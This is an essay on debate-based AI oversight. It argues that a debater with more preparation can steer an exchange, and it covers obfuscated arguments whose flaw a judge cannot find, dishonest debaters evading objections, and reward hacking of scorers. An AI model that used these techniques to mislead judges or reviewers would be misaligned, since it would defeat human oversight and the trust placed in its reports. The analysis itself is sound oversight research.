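# Asymmetric preparation as a weakness in debate-based oversight

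## Debate as a way to check AI answers, and what unequal preparation means

Scalable oversight is the search for ways a weaker overseer can judge the work of a more capable AI system. It is needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people scoring cannot tell a true answer from a false one, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. Debate is one proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each looks for flaws in the other's case, and the weaker overseer only has to decide who won.

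Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. In later work, the judge may be a person or a weaker model. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to let the other's errors pass. Most experiments assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer and a dishonest debater to defend a wrong one. In another common version, a proposer presents a piece of work and a critic looks for its flaws.

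Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The debate leaves out Bali's beaches and the case for Hawaii. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large for a person to read, and a debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only because strong opponents chose it. If Alice had had a better reply at some point, she would have used it.

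The proposal rests on the conjecture that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole false story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. Irving and colleagues treated this as something to test in each setting, and began with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing them and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Both players searched 10,000 continuations before each move and neither had a trained strategy, so the result is for two equally unprepared players.

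### What unlimited computation hides

The formal support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts questions by the time or memory a computer needs to settle them. The judge becomes an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one debater may offer a statement for H to check, H can settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify. If an opponent may reply, the first debater wins only with a statement that survives every possible reply. With more turns, the condition for the first debater to win on a question q becomes

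∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

or, in words: there is an opening statement such that, whatever the reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which H accepts. Irving and colleagues showed that when the number of turns may grow polynomially, debates of this kind settle every question in PSPACE. That class holds all the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it had to run. Perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go is one of them. The theorem requires optimal play, and it lets the debaters compute without limit.

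Counting prime numbers shows how much debate depends on that allowance. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to do a little addition and subtraction along the way, but Bob has to know at every split which half is false, and the best known method for counting the primes below an n-bit number takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps.

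A debater with unlimited computation gains nothing from preparing replies in advance, because it can work out the best reply to anything as soon as it hears it. When computation is limited, preparation can decide the game. Suppose Alice compiled a table of the true prime counts beforehand and now claims that a range contains one more prime than it does. At every split, she can put the whole error into one half and state the other half's count truthfully. Bob has no table and no time to count, so he has to guess which half contains the error. If the range takes twenty splits to become small enough for him to count, his chance of still being on the false branch is one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. Without the table, Alice would do much worse, since invented counts would tend to scatter errors over both halves and Bob would soon run into one.

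Irving and colleagues recognized that debate relies on opponents of roughly equal strength, because a liar who is too strong may say things the other side cannot refute. They proposed running both debaters from the same network weights, which gives them equal ability. They also considered debaters that draw on past debates, and observed that this does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game. A perfect player has no use for a memory of earlier games, but two limited debaters with the same weights can still differ in how much work each has already done.

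A newer paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures the judge's share of the work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide correctly. It proves that for every question in PSPACE (and a slight extension of it), this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that does not follow, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step is in dispute and three more for its claimed result and two inputs. The measure leaves out the debaters' work. They are all-powerful by definition, but one of them still has to find the bad step among the million. The paper lists the case of limited debaters as an open problem.

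Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had noted the same gap three years earlier in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Theory up to then had treated both debaters as computationally unbounded, which left open whether the dishonest one gains an advantage when computation is limited. They closed part of the gap with protocols in which an honest debater needs only polynomial work to beat even an unbounded dishonest opponent, provided it can write out its reasoning in steps that a person could check.

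### Consultancy, or debate with one side missing

Experimenters measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline. Their judges answered hard questions about short stories they had not read, relying on experts who had read them. Most of the experts came from New York University's debate team. Consultants argued for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

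Later results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a gentler baseline, open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it produced itself. On code and logic puzzles, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models. Researchers have also used debate in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a critique turn made models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting the scorer.

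Consultancy is the normal case outside the laboratory. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A debate judge ends up in that position too if the critic is so poorly prepared that it has found nothing useful by the end of the exchange, because the judge then effectively has only one expert to rely on.

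### Preparation and the advantages that resemble it

Preparation is work done before the exchange begins. A debater can prepare for the question by running tests, reading sources and working out replies to likely objections. It can also study its opponent to learn which objections that critic tends to raise and which it tends to miss. Game researchers measure a strategy's weakness to this kind of preparation as exploitability, the amount it loses to an opponent trained specifically against it. Finally, a debater can study the judge to learn what the judge already believes and which kinds of argument it overrates. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' prior beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters, which limited this last kind of preparation. Preparation is asymmetric when the two sides differ in how much of this work they have done or in how useful it is.

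To a judge, unequal preparation looks much like several other advantages. A debater may have private information, such as a document the other side cannot open, may be the more capable model, or may get more computation between turns. A rough test is whether the advantage would vanish if the other side, with its present abilities and access, had prepared for the same number of hours. More preparation would not give the other side access to the document or make it a more capable model. Extra computation between turns is closer to preparation, which is also computation, but by then the debater knows which claim is in dispute and can use all of it on that claim. Preparation covers many claims that may never come up, so its value depends on which claims are disputed.

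Debate experiments have mostly varied information and ability. Irving and colleagues recommended that experimenters replace "thinks better" with "knows more", because no available system could outthink people in every area. One small experiment, *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, varied the judge's information and ability separately. Both debaters ran on the same 70-billion-parameter model and had the same page-long description of a fictional world. The judge could not see the description but could ask another model a set number of yes-or-no questions about it. With no questions allowed, the dishonest debater won more often when the judge was less able, at 18.6% before an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1.9% before a 70-billion-parameter one. With two questions, those rates rose to 26.1% and 9.4%, partly because the judges drew the wrong conclusions from true but irrelevant facts.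 The two debaters were always equally prepared, so the experiment does not show what happens when one is better prepared.

### One model as author and critic

Suppose an AI model has spent fifty hours rewriting the part of a payment system that decides who may approve a transfer, changing sixty files. The model abandoned designs that failed, ran thousands of tests and learned where the old code behaves oddly. A fresh copy of the same model then acts as critic. It can open the same sixty files, but it has a hundredth of the author's compute, or half an hour at the same speed. An engineer or a smaller model will then decide whether the change is safe to merge. The author has no private information in the strict sense, because the critic could rediscover everything by repeating the work, but the critic doesn't have enough compute to do that. The same problem arises with a research report if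 the author chose among dozens of analyses and the critic has time to rerun only one or two.

Half an hour is a realistic allowance for the critic. Automated reviews of code changes take 20 minutes on average, according to the documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, although several agents work in parallel. Human attention is even scarcer. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the tool, reported that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that reviewers were skimming many changes that needed a close reading.

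OpenAI runs something close to the example. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that is the same underlying model as the code's author. They gradually reduced the reviewer's token budget and counted how many known bugs it still found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the author had used, it caught a large share of the serious ones. This is good evidence that checking code can take far less compute than writing it, and it counts against the idea that a hundredfold gap in preparation must make checking fail. But the test has limits. As the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test set also held only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it could not include flaws that would take more compute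 to find than any reviewer had. Finally, the code's author had no chance to respond to the reviewer or draw its attention elsewhere.

Nobody has yet established how large a gap in preparation is tolerable. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who has proposed studying how a grader's compute should scale with that of the agent it grades.

### The claim and the case against it

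For preparation to defeat a debate, three things have to happen in sequence:

1. The better-prepared debater stores analysis that the other side would need a long time to reproduce.
2. It steers the exchange, meaning that it influences which claims come up for examination, towards the ground its analysis covers.
3. Neither the opponent nor the judge can check those claims before the exchange ends.

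In the payment example, suppose the flaw lies in what happens when two approvals arrive at the same moment. The author's fifty hours help it little if the critic opens with that case, because the author has then failed to steer the debate away from the flaw, or if the critic can test each of the author's claims in a minute. The danger is that the debate uses up the critic's half-hour on other files, or on a defence of the approval logic that would take days to verify. There is already experimental support for the second possibility, as *Debate update* found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

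The opposing view is that preparation helps the honest debater at least as much. A debater preparing a true claim finds evidence that fits together because it describes the same facts, while one preparing a false claim has to invent support, and the opponent can attack each invention. In the prime-counting game, an honest Alice also needs the table, because she could not state the right total without it. Some data from Michael and colleagues supports this view. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which preparation should help prevent. Judges were also more accurate with skilled human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, whereas in consultancy they were less accurate when the consultant was more skilled. But this comparison raised the skill of both debaters together, so it doesn't show what happens when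 only the dishonest one improves.

Some evidence hints that extra time helps a dishonest debater more than an honest one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, Amodei and Irving described informal games in which one person truthfully described a picture of a cat or a dog and another lied about it. The honest player tended to win, and to make the game fair they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because a detailed lie is hard to construct on the spot. Michael and colleagues held back each pair of speeches until both were in, since the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay would have revealed who was lying. These are remarks about procedure, not measurements. Still, if lying is hard partly because the liar has to improvise, preparing in advance would make it easier.

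In the payment example, the author is better prepared than the critic whether or not its code is sound. When the code is sound, the author's fifty hours help it defend the right answer, but a judge who trusted it without a debate would have been right anyway. The critic is needed when the code is unsound, and in those cases the fifty hours help the author defend the wrong answer. A direct test would have two copies of one model argue opposite sides, give one copy many more hours than the other, and assign the extra hours at random to the right or the wrong answer. None of the debate experiments described here did that.

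## How prepared analysis lets one side steer the exchange

A debater that has analysed a claim beforehand can recall its reply, while an unprepared opponent has to work one out before its next turn. Researchers can measure the value of this preparation most clearly in games, because they can control how much computing a program does before and during a game.

### What advance work saves during play

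In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The networks trained on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself, and Jones saved copies at successive stages of training. Jones then had the copies play one another, 1,024 games per pair, and used the results to rate each copy relative to perfect play.

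When such a program plays, its network picks out promising moves and a search explores what might follow from them. On the 9×9 board, Jones varied the size of that search from 1 position to 512. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single position.

At this rate, a program with a hundredth of its opponent's training would need about 15 × 15 = 225 times as much search on every move to keep up. Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute during play than in training, and explained the result by noting that a search only has to improve play in one position, whereas training has to improve it in every position that might arise.

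The figure of fifteen does not apply to debate. Training is general practice at a game, but the author in the payment example has the same training as its critic. Its only advantage is that it has done more work on one particular body of code.

Chess programs store analysis of particular positions. An opening book lists positions from the early part of the game with a chosen reply to each, so the program can look up its move and save time for later. Programmers build an endgame tablebase by working backwards from every possible checkmate until they have the result and a best move for every position with few enough pieces. Complete tablebases exist for positions of up to seven pieces, kings included, and a program that has one plays those endings perfectly by looking up each move. Neither helps in the middle of the game, and a player cannot always reach the positions it has prepared. White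 can spend weeks on one line of the Sicilian Defence and never use it, because Black decides whether to play the Sicilian.

Poker programs combine precomputed strategies with calculation during play. Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. It had used around 15 million core hours to develop its strategies, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked, and it ran on 1,400 processor cores during play. For the first half of each hand, it looked up its moves in a precomputed strategy, which poker researchers call a blueprint. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that solving the rest of the game from such an early point took too much computation. Libratus calculated its later moves during the hand. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) reports that adding live search produces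 significantly stronger play than the blueprint alone.

Its successor Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker, needed only 12,400 core hours of advance computation and 28 cores during play. The advance computation was less than a thousandth of its predecessor's, even though the game had more players. One reason is that Pluribus could stop its searches before the end of the hand. Hours of preparation are therefore a poor measure of its usefulness, even between two programs from the same research group.

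Libratus also had to deal with bets that its blueprint did not contain. A program can treat an unfamiliar bet as if it were the nearest familiar one, or it can solve the new situation during play. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) compared the two and found the second far less exploitable, provided the program had time to do it. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes a third component, which worked out strategies for moves that opponents had made and so filled the gaps they had found. A prepared player is thus most vulnerable when an opponent does something it did not prepare for and it keeps using its prepared responses.

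### The same exchange in language models

Language models also allow a trade between compute used in training and compute used when answering. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed the amount of each and asked how best to use both. Small models that had trained for unusually long and then made many attempts at each question beat larger models that had followed the standard recipe. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, the success rate was 49.9% for the small models and 27.3% for the larger ones. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A question counted as a success if any one of the attempts was right, so the method depends on having a way to pick out the right attempt, which a debater choosing its next statement lacks.

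In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested preparation closer to what a debater would do. They split mathematics problems into a background and a question, gave a model the background first, and had it write down inferences that might be useful. When the question arrived, the prepared model needed about a fifth as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to reach the same accuracy. But when both models could think at length after seeing the question, the unprepared one did slightly better on the school-level problems. Lin and colleagues suggest that the prepared notes contained distracting material. They found the same pattern in a software task that required changing several files in a large body of code, where exploring the code beforehand helped only when thinking time was short.

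This suggests that a gap in preparation matters most in debate when turns are short. The finding is less reassuring about the payment system, because a model can solve a school problem from scratch in a few thousand tokens, but the critic cannot redo fifty hours of work in thirty minutes, however freely it is allowed to think.

### Coverage

Preparation helps a debater only if the exchange reaches something they have prepared. Lin and colleagues sorted their school-level questions into five groups by how easily another language model could predict each question from its background. Advance thinking helped more when the questions were more predictable.

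Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, show that preparing for the wrong reply can make a model slower than not preparing at all. Their model guesses what the other person is about to say and works out its response while that person is still typing. In one test it plays 20 Questions, trying to identify an object by asking yes-or-no questions. Without preparation it took 2.15 seconds to respond, in simulated time based on the amount of text it had to generate. The delay fell to 1.03 seconds when its guesses always included the real reply, and to 1.29 seconds when it prepared for a single guess that was right 61% of the time. The delay rose to 2.56 seconds when the researchers made it prepare for the wrong reply. Accuracy hardly changed.

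The benefit also shrank as replies became harder to foresee. For the same model, preparation cut the delay by 52% in 20 Questions, 44% in simulated medical consultations and 24% in a task where the model had to work out what a vague request meant. In Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Anticipate and Learn*, assistants that used idle time to prepare for a user's next need finished in 14.8% fewer turns. The benchmark was designed so that users' needs follow predictably from earlier ones.

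None of these users was trying to avoid the prepared material, but a debate opponent may. How much a debater must then prepare depends heavily on how well it can steer the exchange. Suppose, for illustration, that two debaters alternate for six statements and each has ten options at every turn. There are 10⁶ = 1,000,000 possible exchanges. A debater that fixes its own reply to everything has to allow only for the opponent's three choices, which leaves 10³ = 1,000 lines to prepare. If its choice of topic leaves the opponent only two sensible replies each time, it needs to prepare only 2³ = 8 lines.

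At three minutes of analysis per line, 8 lines take 24 minutes and 1,000 lines take fifty hours. Steering and preparation therefore multiply each other's effect. A debater that can narrow the opponent's replies needs very little advance work, while one that cannot may need fifty hours to prepare for even a short exchange. The gap widens quickly as debates get longer. In a debate of twelve statements, the first debater would have to prepare 64 lines and the second 1,000,000.

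Narrow preparation is also fragile. If the opponent has a 10% chance at each turn of finding a reply outside the expected two, it gives only expected replies across all three turns 73% of the time. After an unexpected reply, the prepared debater has to improvise too. A critic can force this without knowing the flaw by asking a reasonable question that the author did not expect. However, a question chosen at random may also lead the debate away from the flaw.

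Counting the possible lines of argument overstates how much a debater with a general understanding of its subject has to prepare. One fact can answer many objections, just as different orders of moves in chess can lead to the same position. This should favour an honest debater, while a dishonest one has to invent its support and so has more reason to keep the exchange narrow. But if the falsehood is a single defect in otherwise sound code, nearly all of the dishonest debater's answers can be true, and it only has to steer the critic away from that defect.

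### Steering in OpenAI's physics debates

*Writeup* describes debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues watched people steer the exchange in this way. They took most of their later questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts and little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Both debaters understood the answer, but the judge did not.

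Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge over some baseline would not show. Their first judges came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and tended to rush. They then moved to more capable judges who could question the debaters directly. Free-form debate did not work reliably even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate.

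Dishonest debaters often took control of what Barnes and colleagues call the narrative flow. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater did not want to answer, so they claimed not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections still stood. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points without narrowing down the disagreement.

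The dishonest debater would also steer the exchange more subtly, by dividing the problem up in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. A judge who checked the claims one by one would find nothing false. The honest debater then had to attack someone else's analysis, which seemed to go worse than when the honest debater built the main argument and the dishonest one had to attack it.

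These are the experimenters' observations, not measured rates, and they do not isolate the effect of preparation. In at least one of the debates Barnes played both sides, so neither side can have known more than the other. Steering evidently does not require a gap in preparation, but preparation helps a debater choose where to steer. A debater that has already tested the weak and strong parts of its case knows which question to dodge and which one to invite.

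### Taking control of the path away from the debaters

Barnes and colleagues responded with a more rigid format. In each round, both debaters simultaneously submit an argument of two to four short claims, and then both submit objections to the other's argument. Each debater can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. The next round covers only one challenged objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The simultaneous moves were meant to remove any benefit from speaking first or last. Both sides had to build a case and attack one, which addressed a concern, familiar from competitive debate, that one task is easier than the other.

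The format makes evasion harder because a debater can no longer avoid an awkward objection by raising new questions, but it doesn't specify who picks the objection to pursue. Barnes and colleagues had not settled on a method, and to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. That does not disadvantage an honest debater who can win every dispute it has entered. But an honest debater who is short of time may have entered several disputes it cannot yet win, and a better-prepared opponent would choose among those. In the payment example, the critic might correctly object to the handling of simultaneous approvals and also raise a mistaken objection about error messages. The author could concede neither and steer the next round to the error messages.

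Choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences also lets a dishonest debater return to the same question each time it gets to choose, so the debate may never end. In 2020 the OpenAI researchers introduced recursion payments to prevent this. After each round, both sides state whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If only one agrees, it chooses the next claim. If both agree, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither does, the debate stops. The judge gives no weight to a disputed claim that neither side will give up score to examine, so a debater cannot gain from an unsupported assertion just because its opponent declines to pursue it.

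Debaters must give up points to steer the exchange, but the better-prepared side may be more willing to do so. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and a debater loses 5 points for choosing the next claim. A debater that has prepared a branch thoroughly may expect that choosing it will raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 points. An opponent that suspects a flaw but cannot tell where it is may expect a gain of only 2 points from any choice, so it will let the other side choose. The rule works as intended when the honest debater knows which claim is wrong, because that debater then has the most to gain from choosing. The protocol also used cross-examination to deal with shifting definitions, but no part of it solved the case in which neither debater can find the flaw.

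The researchers apparently did not expect newcomers to argue well for the truth without practice. In August 2020 they published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited people to try to break the rules and offered paid work to people willing to train as honest debaters. The honest role required more commitment, ideally at least five hours a week for two months or more. The advertisement contained no results, but a test in which the honest side has trained longer would tend to understate the danger from a better-prepared dishonest side.

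### What a listener can learn from a missing reply

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) analyses how rules about order and relevance affect a listener with little time. In its model, five considerations bear on a decision. Each is equally likely to favour either debater, and the right decision is the one that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five. They cannot lie, but each will mention only considerations that favour its own side, and the listener has time to hear just two. A rule is better if it leads the listener to the wrong decision in fewer of the 2⁵ = 32 possible situations.

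If only one debater speaks and may present two considerations, the best possible rule gives the wrong decision in 4 of the 32 situations. If both debaters present one consideration at the same time, the expected number of errors is 5. If one speaks and the other replies, it falls to 3. The order matters because the listener can require the reply to address the opening statement. One rule that achieves the minimum is:

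| The first debater cites | The second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose the first debater cites consideration 2 and the second can cite neither 3 nor 5. The listener can infer that 3 and 5 also favour the first debater, which makes three out of five and settles the matter after one statement and one missing reply. The rule still fails when only considerations 1, 3 and 5 favour the first debater, when only 1 and 2 do, and when only 3 and 4 do.

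Simultaneous moves perform worst in the model because neither debater can respond to the other's statement, which is a reason to be cautious about using them. OpenAI's format avoids part of this loss by having debaters submit objections after seeing each other's arguments.

Glazer and Rubinstein assumed fully informed debaters, and a small change to their model shows how much the rule relies on that. If only consideration 1 favours the first debater and the other four favour the second, the first debater opens with 1 and the second can win by citing 2. But if the second debater has had time to study only considerations 3, 4 and 5, it has three good points, already a majority, and none of them counts as an answer under the rule. The listener takes its silence on 2 as evidence that 2 is against it, and decides wrongly. A strict relevance rule extracts more information from well-prepared debaters,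 but that strictness also lets the opening speaker target whatever the other side has not yet studied.

### Competitive policy debate

In American policy debate, a contest between human teams, organizers announce the topic in advance, normally for a whole school year, and teams assemble files of quoted evidence and written answers to the arguments they expect. Each of the four speakers in a round gives a long constructive speech, which sets out arguments, and a shorter rebuttal, which may not introduce new ones. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor, many speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as they can.

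Fast delivery from prepared files lets a team steer the debate by making more arguments than its opponents can answer. In the high-school version, the side opposing the motion gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute speech in succession, and the other side then has five minutes to answer both. At 300 words a minute, it has 1,500 words to answer 3,900. It has to leave some arguments unanswered or barely answered, and its opponents can devote their final speech to those. The post recommends the ban on new arguments in rebuttals for AI debate because it stops a team from saving a surprise for the end, but the ban doesn't limit how many arguments a team can introduce earlier.

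This is weak evidence about oversight. Teams argue assigned sides of policy questions that have no agreed answer, so win records cannot show how often the better-prepared side won while being wrong. Both teams also have the same months to prepare, and prepare for both sides of the topic. The post describes the rules from experience and offers no measurements. Two former debaters who have experimented with AI debate replied that people can learn more from human formats about how debate can fail than about how to design it. One added that human competitors have to lay out their whole case in the opening speeches, whereas AI debate is meant for arguments far too large for anyone to state in full.

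## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find in time

When an argument is too large for anyone to state in full, the judge sees only the parts that the debaters choose to examine. An honest debater therefore has to find the other side's mistake before it can show the judge. The rules from OpenAI's physics debates made evasion harder but didn't remove this requirement. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often get around those rules with an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

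They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In such an argument, a few wrong steps make the reasoning fail, but there are too many steps to search and neither debater knows which ones are wrong. Both know the conclusion is false, but the honest debater can only say that each step has some small chance of being the mistake. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create obfuscated arguments, and that these were hard to tell apart from honest ones.

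### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano used RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a public factoring challenge, to illustrate the problem. The number is composite, meaning it is a product of smaller numbers, and a computer can establish this quickly without finding any of them. If an odd number n is prime, then 2^(n−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 cannot be prime. The calculation does not reveal the factors 3 and 5. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable version of the same idea, works on numbers with hundreds of digits.

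*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dishonest debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent picks an interval to dispute, the debater divides that interval in the same way, and so on. Almost all of these claims are true. The opponent knows that at least one is false, but anyone who could reliably pick the false one at each split could soon factor the number.

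Suppose each round has ten intervals and exactly one, equally likely to be any of the ten, contains the smaller factor. An opponent who guesses will still be on the false branch after three rounds in only one debate out of 1,000, and narrowing the search to a single candidate would take about 300 rounds. In the prime-counting game described earlier, the dishonest debater needed a table of true counts to keep her opponent from finding her error, but no table is needed here because neither debater knows where the false claim is.

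The example works only while factoring is hard, and nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit factors of a smaller challenge number, found in September 2026 with help from Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years with an adapted version of existing software. *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports progress against 1024-bit numbers, but none that threatens 2048-bit numbers.

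It is less clear what AI companies know privately. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from a US government warning that the weakness probably concerns elliptic curves, and that RSA, the encryption scheme that depends on factoring, might be safe for now. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that the public wording does not settle this. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advising people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA are affected.

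No published method can factor RSA-2048 on existing computers, though an unpublished one might. A fast factoring method would invalidate this example but wouldn't solve the problem, because the example could be replaced with any question where it is easy to learn that an argument contains a flaw but hard to find it.

### What the judge sees

The honest debater in the factoring example would cite the quick test and offer a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can respond as the honest one did to the intervals, by insisting that the proof contains a mistake but admitting that it cannot find the mistake. However far the judge examines either argument, the exchange ends at a statement that one debater calls true and the other calls very probably true. The judge would find every checked step correct in the honest argument and almost every checked step correct in the dishonest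 one.

A judge could still tell these two arguments apart. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that the proof behind the test is fairly short, and that finding a mistake in it would be much easier than finding a factor of RSA-2048. If a capable opponent cannot find a mistake in a short proof, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor is no sign that the number is prime. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat a debate. The difficulty arises when the honest debater's case is also long, because an opponent's failure to find a mistake in it is then only weak evidence that it is correct.

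The honest arguments in the physics debates were often long. Barnes and Christiano published two that contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. If 30 claims all have to be true and a judge is 99% sure of each one independently, the judge should be only 0.99³⁰, or 74%, sure of the conclusion. At 96% per claim, that falls to 29%. These small doubts could therefore lead a careful judge to reject a sound argument, just as they should lead it to reject an unsound one.

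Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would identify the dishonest arguments. One candidate was that such an argument does not reflect how the debater arrived at its belief, but this is often true of honest experts' arguments too. Experts often reach an answer through intuitions that a layperson does not share, and have to replace them with explicit steps. An expert may also sense that an argument is contrived but be unable to persuade a judge. Barnes said that some of the mechanics arguments looked suspicious because reasoning about energy is usually simpler, but would have had no such instinct about quantum physics.

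### Spot checks

If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the judge can do no better than check steps at random. The chance of success depends on how many steps have to be wrong before the conclusion fails. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the figures are:

| Wrong steps needed to overturn the conclusion | Chance that 20 random checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 9,500 |
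| 100 | 18% | about 300 |
| 2,500 | 99.7% | 11 |

Software often belongs in the first row. In the payment system described earlier, the author could have changed sixty files correctly except for one line that mishandles simultaneous approvals, and the change would be unsafe. By contrast, a claim that the new code is faster for most customers could still be true even if hundreds of measurements were faulty. If enough of them were faulty to make the claim false, a reviewer who repeated a dozen would probably notice.

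A debater can end up in the first row without writing out 10,000 steps, because most of the argument can stay implicit until someone asks about it. Barnes and Christiano gave a small example from formal logic in which a false claim rests on four supporting claims. Exactly one of the four is false, and each is equally likely to be false. The debater can keep splitting the claims until the chance that any given one is false is as small as they like. If each round doubles the number of claims, 14 rounds produce more than 10,000.

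Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for someone to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions depend on arguments that meet neither condition.

### What limited debaters can prove

By adding cross-examination, the OpenAI researchers extended the PSPACE result for unlimited debaters to a larger class of questions, in which the full argument can be exponentially long if a person can understand each step. They hoped that real models, though limited, would have learned good enough shortcuts to guide a judge through arguments of that size.

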